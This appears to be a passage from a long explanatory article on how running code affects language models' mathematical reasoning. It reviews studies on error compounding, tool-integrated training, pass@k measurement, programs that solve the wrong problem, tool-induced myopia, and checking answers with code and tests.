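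Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both set to reason at length:

| Depth | Sol without tools | Sol with code | Opus without tools | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's attempts with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Even counting these as failures, Sol solved 88% of the puzzles with code and 1% without. Sol could apply the method without tools, as its perfect score at depth 15 shows, but it could not do so thousands of times without a mistake.

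These tests compare prose with executed code, so by themselves they have the weakness that Tong and colleagues set out to fix. The models may have done better because writing a program led them to a better method. Koplow and colleagues therefore ran a control with two small Qwen models, of 4 and 30 billion parameters. They took cases in which a model had solved the puzzle at depth 31 by running code, and kept the whole exchange in its context, including the working program and its output. They then gave the model new data for depth 32, told it that it could no longer run anything, and let it make one prediction and revise it up to three times.

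Both models were given a correct program and could revise their answers several times, but they couldn't run the program, and neither did better than chance. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 0.2% to 0% after its revisions, while the larger model's stayed at 0.4%.

This control is limited because the small models were already close to chance at this depth without tools, so the calculation may have been too long for them in any form. Seeing a program might still help at a depth where a model sometimes succeeds on its own. Koplow and colleagues did not run this control with Sol or Opus.

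Another of their experiments suggests that running code helps a model repair its program as well as avoid slips. At depth 127, the 30-billion-parameter model often needed to run code only once, but the 4-billion-parameter model needed several attempts, using the results and error messages to repair its program. A model that only simulates its code doesn't get this feedback, because any mistake in its simulation can hide a mistake in the program.

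Koplow and colleagues designed their artificial puzzle to have no shortcuts, but someone who spots a pattern can solve many real problems in fewer steps. They note that the depth at which accuracy collapses will vary with the task.

### How well models simulate programs

Models simulate their own programs badly, yet other studies have found that they are good at predicting what a program prints. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models, on 427 Python programs with 12 inputs each. Their predictions were correct in 85% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input.

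These programs were short, averaging 8 and 12 lines in the two collections. By the *p*ⁿ formula for compounding errors, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right has a 95% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, but only a 14% chance of completing 2,000, about the number in the puzzle at depth 127. Such a model can therefore score very well on short programs and poorly on long calculations. The models Tong and colleagues used were also mostly weaker, and many of their tasks involve large searches.

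The mistakes that Abdollahi and colleagues found fit this explanation. Models failed about twice as often on extreme inputs, such as very long lists or very large numbers, as on ordinary ones. Computation errors were the most common. Gemini, for example, calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 and counted 96 items in a list of 100. The programs that caused failures had fewer branches on average than the others, so complicated structure was not the main problem.

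Abdollahi and colleagues then used Python to calculate the correct value for each of 439 computation errors and gave it to the model at the point of the error. This corrected 58% of the final answers. In the remaining cases, the model failed to use the value properly, had made other mistakes or made new ones later. An interpreter that runs the whole program avoids these problems because the model never has to carry an intermediate value forward.

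Newer models show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, and gives each program one input that produces a shorter run and another that produces a longer one. In one case, a loop runs 5 times on the first input and 1,002 times on the second. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted 93.0% of the outputs for short runs and 77.0% for long ones. With its reasoning set to the minimum, the figures were 46.2% and 32.9%.

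Across all the model settings and Python programs, 528 predictions went from correct to wrong when the program ran longer, and 147 went from wrong to correct. Length may not be the only cause, since longer inputs also produce larger numbers, different branches and longer answers. When Chen, Bucur and colleagues adjusted for other differences, they found no clear separate effect of the number of steps. Their results are consistent with errors building up over a long run, but don't prove that they do.

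A model's prediction can also depend on details that make no difference to Python. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions. GPT-5.2 predicted 99% of the original outputs. Its accuracy fell to 76% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with unrelated ones, which did not change what the functions did, and to 80% when they kept the original names but used new inputs. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98% or above in both tests, so not all models have this weakness, and GPT-5.2 may have seen the original functions in training. Still, a program has one meaning only if its executor follows the rules of the language, and a model that simulates the program may not follow them.

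*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that simulation can help models reason about programs that would be slow, expensive or impossible to run. It identifies complex operations, such as multiplying large numbers, as the main limitation.

A model can also predict a program's output correctly without following the program correctly. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) compares models' predictions with the values that an interpreter records at intermediate points. One model with 7 billion parameters got 85.6% of final outputs right but only 63.5% of intermediate values. A model trained on the intermediate values as well got 91.6% of final outputs and 80.7% of intermediate values right. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a related weakness in the tests by Chen, Bucur and colleagues. On the longer runs, it predicted the values of selected variables correctly in only 65.5% of cases when the program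 stopped partway through a loop, and in 63.5% when it stopped just after the loop. Running the program in Python with an added `print` statement would show those values.

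## Why running code widens the range of problems a model can solve

Running code raises a model's average score. The model could be solving the same problems more reliably, or it could be solving problems it could not solve before. Lin and Xu, who treat code and search as instances of the same process, set out to prove that tools let a model solve new problems.

Training alone often does not widen the range of problems a model can solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning without tools, giving each at least 1,024 attempts per question in their main tests. After training, one small model was more accurate on a single attempt and solved 48 questions it had never solved before, but it no longer solved 175 that it had previously solved at least once.

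### Guessing what a tool would return

Lin and Xu describe a model's range by its support, the set of responses it can produce with a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues point out that the formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so the support includes every finite text, even correct solutions that the model would practically never write. Lin and Xu therefore also use a threshold, ε, and count only responses with a probability above it.

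The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that assigns every input a random string of *m* bits and always returns the same string for the same input. When asked for the oracle's output on some input, a model with access to the oracle makes one call and copies the result. A model without access has no pattern to learn from, so it has to guess, and its chance of being right is 2⁻ᵐ, which is about one in a million for 20 bits and about 3 in 10³⁹ for 128 bits, the length of an MD5 code. Whatever the threshold, if the string is long enough, the probability of the correct response is below the threshold for the model without access and above it for the model with access.

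Lin and Xu also have to show that the model with the tool can still produce every solution the text-only model can. They argue that it can always ignore the tool and write what the text-only model would have written. This argument works for ordinary support, but it can fail for support above a threshold, which is what their theorem uses. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the text-only model writes a particular prose solution 2% of the time. If the model with the tool uses code in nine responses out of ten and otherwise behaves identically, it writes that solution only 0.2% of the time, so the solution is no longer in its support above the threshold.

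Counting questions instead of responses removes part of this problem. Wu and colleagues treat a question as accessible if the total probability of all correct responses to it exceeds the threshold. A question can therefore remain accessible when a model replaces a prose solution with a program. Other questions can become inaccessible because using code leads the model to wrong answers, so only an experiment can show whether the gains outweigh the losses.

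A Python interpreter also differs from a random oracle because a model could in principle work through any program step by step in text. Even MD5, whose output looks random, follows a published procedure. The proof shows that a model can't guess such an output, but it doesn't rule out the model calculating it through a long series of steps.

### The cost in tokens

Lin and Xu also argue that the calculation may be too long to write out. They count every token a response uses, including the question, the model's own text, and whatever the tool receives and returns. They treat all responses that carry out the same core algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is feasible under a budget of *B* tokens if the model has a non-zero probability of producing a response that carries it out in at most *B* tokens.

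For example, how many whole numbers below ten million have digits that add up to 30? A program can try them all:

```python
count = 0
for n in range(10_000_000):
    if sum(int(d) for d in str(n)) == 30:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

This program takes a few dozen tokens to write and prints 504315. A model that went through the same numbers in prose would need at least one token for each, or at least ten million tokens. That is over 600 times the limit of 16,384 tokens per response in Lin and Xu's experiments. Raising the upper bound to a hundred million would make the prose ten times longer but add only one zero to the program.

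Bai and colleagues measured shorter responses, which fits this argument. The reduction in length depends on running the program, as did nearly all of the accuracy gain that Tong and colleagues measured.

The theorem is about strategies, though, and a problem may have more than one. A text-only model could answer the digit question with a counting formula, in which C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*:

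C(36, 6) − 7·C(26, 6) + 21·C(16, 6) − 35·C(6, 6) = 504,315.

A model can work through these four terms in prose, though the loop is too long for that. An interpreter lets the model solve a problem it otherwise couldn't only if no such shortcut exists or the model can't find it.

Lin and Xu's wording of the theorem is also too strong. They write that code has the advantage at some problem size "for any token budget". But a model with a billion tokens could use 100 tokens on each of the ten million numbers, and a large enough budget would cover any calculation of fixed length. In their proof, Lin and Xu choose the problem size after the budget. This supports the weaker claim that for every budget, some problem is large enough that reasoning in prose would exceed the budget while code would still fit. The weaker claim still matters because real models have limits, but the theorem doesn't show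 how many of the problems people ask about are that large.

The number of tokens that code requires stays constant as a problem grows only when the program needs little data from the model. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, a single library call solves a system of linear equations with 1,000 unknowns. Such a system has a million coefficients, which the model has to write into the program unless a file or a simple rule supplies them. Printing the solution adds 1,000 more numbers.

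The definition of feasibility also ignores running time. A few lines of Python, well within the token budget, can try every round trip through 25 cities. But there are about 3 × 10²³ of these trips, so a computer that checked a billion per second would need about ten million years. Adding a time limit would fix this and preserve most of code's advantage, since computers run loops far faster than models write text.

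Finally, the definition counts a strategy as feasible if the model has any non-zero probability of producing it, so it includes a program that the model would write once in a trillion attempts.

### The experiment with Qwen3-8B

Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to reason with Python on 10,000 mathematical problems. They then compared it with a text-only model using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. To estimate this for one problem, researchers sample *n* answers, of which *c* are correct, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* includes a correct one:

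pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If 2 of 256 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.8% and pass@256 is 100%. Pass@*k* mainly measures how reliable a model is when *k* is small, and is meant to show which problems the model can solve at all when *k* is large.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | With code | 78.3% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Text only | 63.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
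| AIME 2025 | With code | 68.4% | 93.4% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Text only | 51.8% | 78.1% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | With code | 51.3% | 75.5% | 82.0% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | Text only | 35.9% | 59.4% | 68.4% |

The AIME, an American school competition, has only 30 problems each year, so the gap on AIME 2025 at 256 attempts is just three problems (29 against 26). Omni-MATH-512 gives better evidence because it has 512 hard competition problems. The model with code solved 79 of them (15.4%) that the text-only model missed in all 256 attempts, and missed 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model solved. Some of those nine misses may be bad luck, but they show why we can't simply assume in the theorem that a model given a tool can still solve every problem it could solve without one.

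The two models do not seem to have had the same training. Lin and Xu trained a text-only model on the same problems and plot its accuracy during training, but in the pass@k results they describe only the model with code as trained by reinforcement learning and label the other simply as Qwen3-8B. The gap is therefore probably due to both the interpreter and the extra training.

Extra training can have a large effect on pass@1. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning without tools raised the accuracy of an earlier version of the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 from 42.8% to 55.5%, but pass@64 stayed at 83.3%. This suggests training explains less of the gap at high *k*. It may still explain some, because *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that models trained on tasks with several rounds of interaction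 kept their lead over the original models as the number of attempts grew.

The limit on response length also affects the scores. When the Qwen team allowed up to 38,912 tokens instead of 16,384, text-only Qwen3-8B scored 67.3% on AIME 2025, almost level with the 68.4% that Lin and Xu report with code. This supports the argument that code saves tokens, but it also suggests that much of the gap at pass@1 comes from problems that the model could have solved in prose with more tokens.

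A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. By a formula from Wu and colleagues, 256 failures show with 95% confidence only that the model's chance of success per attempt is below 1 − 0.05^(1/256), or about 1.2%. In their tests, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters solved all 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 8,192 attempts.

That result may be partly due to luck, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer about 23% of the time within 256 attempts and almost always within 8,192. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that a large *k* therefore confuses ability with chance, especially for numerical answers. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of *k* between 2 and 32. On Omni-MATH-512, the model with code leads by 16 to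 17 points across that range, so its advantage does not depend on lucky guesses.

### Problems that do not look computational

An interpreter might help only with problems that a standard algorithm can solve. To test this, Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH-512 problem from 1 to 5, based on the problem and an outline of its solution. A 5 means a textbook algorithm solves the problem with almost no mathematical insight, a 3 means computation works after a significant insight, and a 1 means the problem is abstract and computation can't solve it.

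The model with code had its largest advantage on the most algorithmic problems. On less algorithmic problems, rated 1 to 2.5, it still led by about 9 points at pass@256, though that lead includes any effect of the extra training. The ratings also come from a single language model that saw only one solution outline per problem, and a problem whose standard solution is abstract may have another that uses computation.

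Lin and Xu's examples show how code can help with such problems. One concerns a polygon with *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of a different length *b*, inscribed in a circle of radius *a* + *b*. The question is how many pairs of *m* and *n* up to 100 make this possible. The model used geometry to derive an equation in prose, with *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*):

*m*·arcsin(*x*/2) + *n*·arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π.

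It then wrote a program that looked for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs and counted 940. Solving the problem required both the derivation and the search.

In another problem, the model used code to experiment while looking for the largest number with a certain property involving the roots of cubic equations. A simple case suggested √3, so the model used Python to compute the roots of several other cubics, found that they were consistent with √3, and then turned to an algebraic argument in prose. The remaining pattern is ordinary calculation. In a geometry problem, the model worked out a method and some coordinates in prose and used Python for the lengthy vector arithmetic.

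*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that models often use code to explore a problem, for example by computing small cases to find a pattern. When a language model labelled the main purpose of the code in solved competition problems, it chose exploration more often than precise arithmetic.

It is less clear that more experimenting makes a model more accurate. Lin and Xu trained further versions of their model to run code earlier. They first added a bonus for early code to the reward, but training became unstable. The training method scores each response relative to others for the same problem, so when all of them were correct, the reward for correctness cancelled out. About half of the correct responses were then penalized only because they ran code later than average. Lin and Xu instead adjusted each response's relative score, called its advantage, directly and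 capped the adjustment so that correct answers never counted as failures.

On AIME 2025, this moved the average first use of code from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and average code runs per response rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy did not measurably change. With only 30 problems, the test could have missed a small benefit, but it provides no evidence that experimenting earlier and more often accounts for the gains from code.

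### The same argument for search

Lin and Xu extend their theory to search engines, proof checkers, external memory and games, and call Python "merely one instantiation of a broader principle". If a user asks for the exact number of votes a candidate won last week, a model without search has to guess the digits, just as it would have to guess a random oracle's output. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) cites the theory as a reason to use tools in general, and names the interpreter and the search engine as the two main examples.

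The argument that a model without the tool has to guess applies better to search than to code. A model could in principle work out a program's output with a long enough calculation, but it can't work out a vote count it has never seen.

The token argument applies less well to search. Lin and Xu write that search also makes more strategies feasible when the retrieved text would be too long for the model to write itself. But they count whatever a tool returns toward the token budget, so a 2,000-token page uses 2,000 tokens whether the search engine or the model produces it. Code saves tokens because a short loop can replace a long calculation, but a page of facts can't be shortened this way.

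*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) measured how much search widens the range of problems a model can solve. It used 100 questions that require two linked facts. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model has to identify the director first. The table shows the share of questions that each version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

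| Version of the model | No search | Up to 1 search | Up to 2 searches | Up to 5 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 67% | 76% | 77% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 9% | 71% | 80% | 81% |
| Trained on example solutions | 20% | 54% | 72% | 73% |

Each row compares a model with itself, which separates the effect of the tool from the effect of training. Search added 74 points for the original model, and reinforcement learning added only 4 more. A similar comparison for code would give Qwen3-8B an interpreter without any further training. The 74 points are weak evidence of how helpful search is in general, because Zhai and colleagues chose questions that depend on looking things up. The tool also searched only ten paragraphs per question, two of which contained the necessary facts.

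Lin and Xu's theory therefore explains why tools help, but not why code would be special as a formal statement of reasoning. A random oracle also widens a model's support, even though it contains no readable steps. The token argument is closer to Bai and colleagues' claim, because a few lines of code can replace ten million steps only if the rules of the language determine what those lines do. But the argument also applies to a short SQL query that counts ten million rows in a database.

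## How code that runs correctly can still mislead

A program can run without error and follow its instructions correctly, and the model's answer can still be wrong or unproved. The program may solve a different problem from the one the user posed, check a limited number of cases when the claim covers infinitely many, or print a plausible number that the model uses without testing it. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, about 70% of the failed programs ran normally and printed a wrong answer.

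### Programs that solve the wrong problem

Two positive whole numbers have a greatest common divisor of 6 and a least common multiple of 126. What is the smallest possible value of their sum? Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, gave this problem to a version of GPT-4 that could run Python. They allowed it to use code only once. The model correctly recalled that the product of the two numbers equals 6 × 126, or 756, and wrote a program to find the pair of factors with the smallest sum. Here is a simplified version:

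```python
product = 6 * 126
pairs = [(d, product // d) for d in range(1, product + 1)
         if product % d == 0]
print(min(sum(pair) for pair in pairs))
```

The program prints 55, the sum of 27 and 28. Their product is 756, as required, but their greatest common divisor is 1. The program leaves out the condition that this divisor must be 6, so it solves an easier problem. The correct answer is 60, the sum of 18 and 42.

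Code did not cause this formalisation error, since the model left out the same condition when Zhou and colleagues told it not to use code. It also answered 57, overlooking that 27 and 28 had the smallest sum among the pairs it had listed. Python prevented only the second mistake. When the model could use code without limit, it noted in prose that both numbers must be multiples of 6, and its next programs led it to 60.

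Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues found a similar shift when they classified GPT-5-nano's errors on AIME problems. When the model explored several lines of reasoning in prose, 41.4% of its errors were arithmetic mistakes and 34.5% were logical errors. When it wrote its whole solution as a program, 56.2% of its errors came from misinterpreting the problem and 31.3% from misusing library functions. The last two percentages match 9 and 5 errors out of 16, so the sample was small.

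The problem also occurs in stricter formal languages. *FormalRx* (2026) describes wrongly translated theorems that still compile in the proof language Lean. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) describes programs that pass a formal verifier but fail known test cases.

### Finite checks and proofs

The formula *n*² + *n* + 41, discussed earlier, gives a prime in its first 40 cases, which a short program can confirm:

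```python
from sympy import isprime

print(all(isprime(n * n + n + 41) for n in range(40)))
```

It prints `True`. With `range(41)` in place of `range(40)`, it prints `False`, because at *n* = 40 the value is 41². No number of successful cases can prove a claim about infinitely many numbers, though a single exception disproves it. A longer search would find more exceptions, but a short argument in prose shows that there are infinitely many, since all three terms of the formula are divisible by 41 whenever *n* is a positive multiple of 41.

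A finite check can be a proof if an argument shows that the remaining cases don't matter. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) gives an example that lacks this argument. The problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that tried different starting numbers up to a limit. The script found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. For the first, 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave them as its answer.

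The answer is right, and two inequalities would have proved it. If the smallest number is *n*, the two products on the left add up to at least

*n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) = 2*n*² + 6*n* + 2.

The product on the right is at most

(*n* + 4)(*n* + 5) = *n*² + 9*n* + 20.

The two sides can be equal only if *n*² − 3*n* − 18 ≤ 0, so *n* is at most 6. A script that tries every pairing for *n* from 1 to 6 therefore completes the proof. The model's code was almost sufficient, but it lacked a justification for stopping at a particular number.

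### Clean runs and error messages

Zhou and colleagues also asked for the smallest positive whole number *x* for which 100,000,000/*x*⁴ is less than 1. The model used Python to calculate the fourth root of 100,000,000 and gave the result, 100, as its answer. But at *x* = 100 the fraction is exactly 1, so the correct answer is 101. The calculation was correct, and because it produced a positive whole number, there was no obvious sign that another step was needed.

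Bai and colleagues suggest that code often misleads a model despite running without errors. They examined 960 responses to AIME problems, 16 for each of 60 problems. In 36.0% of the wrong responses, every code snippet ran, while 39.4% of the correct ones contained at least one snippet that had failed. They conclude that code that runs may be more likely to mislead the model than code that fails, because the model tends to accept the result without further checks.

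The same figures look different when we start from the code and ask how often the answer was right. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every snippet ran | 209 | 221 | 49% |
| At least one snippet failed | 136 | 394 | 26% |

A response in which all the code ran was almost twice as likely to be correct, so a clean run is still a good sign but far from a guarantee. Problem difficulty probably explains part of the gap, since hard problems are likely to produce both more failed code and more wrong answers.

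An error message can nevertheless help more than a clean run. It shows that something is wrong, and often which line is responsible, which can prompt the model to revise its reasoning. The program that printed 55 produced no such signal. In 43 of the 960 responses, an earlier snippet failed but the last one ran, and 17 of these responses (40%) were correct. When the last snippet failed, 119 of 487 (24%) were correct. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' view that repairing code helps, but easier problems may also have had code that was easier to repair.

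A model can also write assertions that stop a program with an error when a required condition fails. If the program for the divisor problem had included an assertion that the greatest common divisor of the chosen pair is 6, it would have stopped at 27 and 28 instead of printing 55.

### The small gain in geometry

Bai and colleagues compared how much code helped with algebra, number theory, combinatorics and geometry problems from AIME 2024 and OlymMATH. It helped substantially with the first three but only slightly with geometry, even after reinforcement learning. They argue that geometry depends more on setting up the right spatial picture than on precise calculation, so running code cannot correct a flawed set-up.

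The example in their preprint does not support this explanation well. It concerns a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, whose opposite edges are equal, with lengths √41, √80 and √89. A point inside is the same distance from all four faces, and the problem asks for that distance. The model correctly planned to divide three times the volume by the total surface area. Its program printed about 2.06, which the model converted to 8√5/7.

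Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's assumption that three of the faces have equal areas. But every face has edges of √41, √80 and √89, so all four areas are equal and the assumption was right. Each face has an area of 6√21 and the volume is 160/3, so the correct distance is

3 × (160/3) / (4 × 6√21) = 20√21/63 ≈ 1.45.

The printed value of 2.06 was therefore wrong, which points to a mistake in how the program calculated the volume or the area. In its prose, the model then wrongly equated 2.06 with 8√5/7, which is about 2.56. One more line of Python would have revealed this second mistake. The spatial picture was sound, but the model did not check its calculation or its conversion.

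Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues found the opposite pattern on OlympiadBench, where geometry and combinatorics gained the most from code. One sample problem attaches squares to two sides of a triangle with sides of 4, 6 and 8, and asks for the distance between two corners of the squares. Giving the corners coordinates turns this into an algebra problem, and their method correctly gave 2√10, though they note that it struggles with geometric proofs that don't use coordinates. How much code helps in geometry probably depends on how many of the problems a model can turn into equations, and on whether it knows how to do so. Bai and colleagues tested a small model, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems across all subjects.

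### Tool-induced myopia

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues examined whether access to Python makes a model's reasoning worse even when its answers improve. They use the term tool-induced myopia when a model calls the tool correctly and the code runs, but the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The script that searched for six consecutive integers is one of their examples. Using Python to evaluate a determinant within a full derivation does not count as myopia.

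The study first appeared in November 2025 and has since been revised. For its test set, PYMATH, the researchers collected competition problems and had GPT-5 select those for which Python is useful but not sufficient. This left 1,679 problems, of which they used 1,000 for testing. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the selected problems and both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of them, so up to a quarter of the problems may not belong in the set.

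Seven models attempted the problems with and without a code interpreter. Besides accuracy, the study used three measures of reasoning, which it applied only to correct answers:

- The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks. A lower rate is better.
- The win rate is how often GPT-5 preferred one version's solution to the other's, based on errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic.
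- The step score comes from a separate model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematical reasoning. A higher score is better.

In the table, an arrow leads from the result without Python to the result with it. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate with Python | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
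| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

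Python raised average accuracy by 5.5 points, but all three average measures of reasoning got worse. The miss rate rose for every model. With Python, the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but, in nearly all cases, more errors of logic, assumption and strategy.

o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 are exceptions. GPT-5 preferred the solutions they wrote with Python, narrowly for o4-mini and clearly for Opus. These two models also had by far the largest gains in accuracy, while the other five gained only 1.3 points on average. Opus had the highest win rate even though it used Python on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, which suggests that using Python doesn't always weaken reasoning.

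Within most models, however, reasoning got worse as the number of calls rose. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped the solutions by number of calls (0–3, 4–7, 8–11, and 12 or more). With more calls, the version without Python won more of the comparisons, the miss rate generally rose and the step score typically fell. Models probably make more calls on harder problems, which could explain part of this trend. Difficulty is less likely to explain the change in win rate, because each comparison is between two solutions to the same problem.

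The measures have weaknesses. GPT-5 selected the problems, chose the winners, counted the missing steps and classified the errors, and it was also one of the seven models in the test. The miss rate penalizes valid solutions that take a different approach from the reference, and solutions with code may do this more often. The step score puts GPT-4.1 far above GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems, so the score seems to be a poor guide to the quality of long solutions. Python let some models answer more problems correctly, and if the additional problems were harder, results on these measures could get worse without any change in how a model reasons about the rest.

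Two of the researchers also read 70 solutions, ten from each model, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3%. They chose solutions that already looked suspicious on the other measures, so the figure confirms that the behaviour exists but is a poor estimate of how common it is.

Whether this behaviour is a fault also depends on what the user needs. If the user wants only the three sets of integers, a search that goes far enough is sufficient, but explaining why there are no others requires the inequalities.

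### Prompts and preference training

Each remedy addresses some of these failures better than others:

| Remedy | What it can catch or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt or training that favours derivation | A finite check in place of a proof | A misread question |
| A check of the answer against the question | A missing condition, or an answer given too early | A condition that the check also leaves out |
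| Tests against known cases | A program that solves the wrong problem | Inputs that the tests don't cover |
| A second independent program | A mistake in only one of the programs | A misreading that both programs share |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two ways of encouraging GPT-4.1 to derive its results. In one, they added a sentence after each problem telling the model to treat code and its output "only as helpful hints" and to reach the solution through mathematical reasoning. GPT-5 chose the resulting solutions over those of the ordinary version with Python in 52.7% of comparisons, but the miss rate barely changed and accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% that GPT-4.1 scored without Python.

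The other was preference training, which teaches a model to favor one kind of response over another. Each training example paired two solutions with the same intermediate and final results. The preferred one came from the prompt above, and the rejected one was a rewritten version that replaced some of the reasoning with the tool's output. The trained model won 58.2% of comparisons with the ordinary version, and its miss rate fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance, and the step score fell. The training seems to have changed how the model presents and supports its solutions more than how many problems it can solve. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they tried to train models in better reasoning habits.

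A prompt can also target a specific failure. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), the instructions for writing proofs forbid the model from claiming that something holds for all *N* after checking only *N* = 1 to 3.

### Checking an answer with code

In the example with the fourth root, Zhou and colleagues got the model to correct its answer by asking it to verify the answer with code. The model substituted 100 into the original inequality and got `False`, then tried 101 and got `True`. The check works because it tests the answer against the condition in the question instead of repeating the calculation that led to the answer.

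On MATH, a large set of competition problems, accuracy was 69.7% without verification, 73.5% when the researchers asked the model to verify its answers with code, and 69.3% when they asked for verification in prose. The code prompt also required Python at every step of the solution, which may account for some of the gain. When the model's check succeeded, its answer was correct 95.9% of the time.

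The gain in geometry was only 0.6 points, although the model had initially solved just 53.4% of those problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many geometry problems require a model to understand diagrams.

The results of such checks can also improve a vote among several answers. In one example, six of ten attempts to find the 39th decimal digit of 1/19 gave 5, and four gave the correct answer, 2. Zhou and colleagues gave each answer a weight of 1 if its check succeeded, 0.5 if the check was inconclusive and 0.2 if it failed. The correct answer then won by 3.5 to 2.3. Across the whole MATH dataset, these weights raised the accuracy of a vote among 16 answers from 83.5% to 84.3%.

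These results come from a 2023 model, but newer work uses the same idea. *BiVerify* (November 2026) combined a check that starts from the answer with one that follows the steps of the solution, and accepted only answers that passed both. This was more accurate overall than either check alone. Assertions inside a program had a smaller measured effect. When Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues removed them, accuracy on 60 AIME problems fell from 61.7% to 58.5%, or about two problems.

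### Tests against known cases

A test runs a program on an input whose correct output is already known. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied how well models test their own work in finite element analysis, in which engineers divide an object into small pieces to calculate how it bends, stretches or vibrates. Six models worked on 17 programming tasks in two systems that let them run and revise their code. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (27%) were wrong.

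One of the systems accepted a program only if the model's most recent run had ended without an error. It still received 146 of the 249 wrong programs, each after a clean run.

The researchers had language models examine why the agents' own checks had missed the mistakes. In 73.1% of the cases, the tests did not cover the conditions that mattered. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general consistency checks, which a wrong program can pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program, so the program passed them. A case could fall into several categories. The three models assigned identical categories in only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest, so these shares are approximate.

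A model can be good at writing programs but poor at writing tests. Without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in 87.1% of attempts, the best result of 15 models. But on average, only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected faulty ones, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

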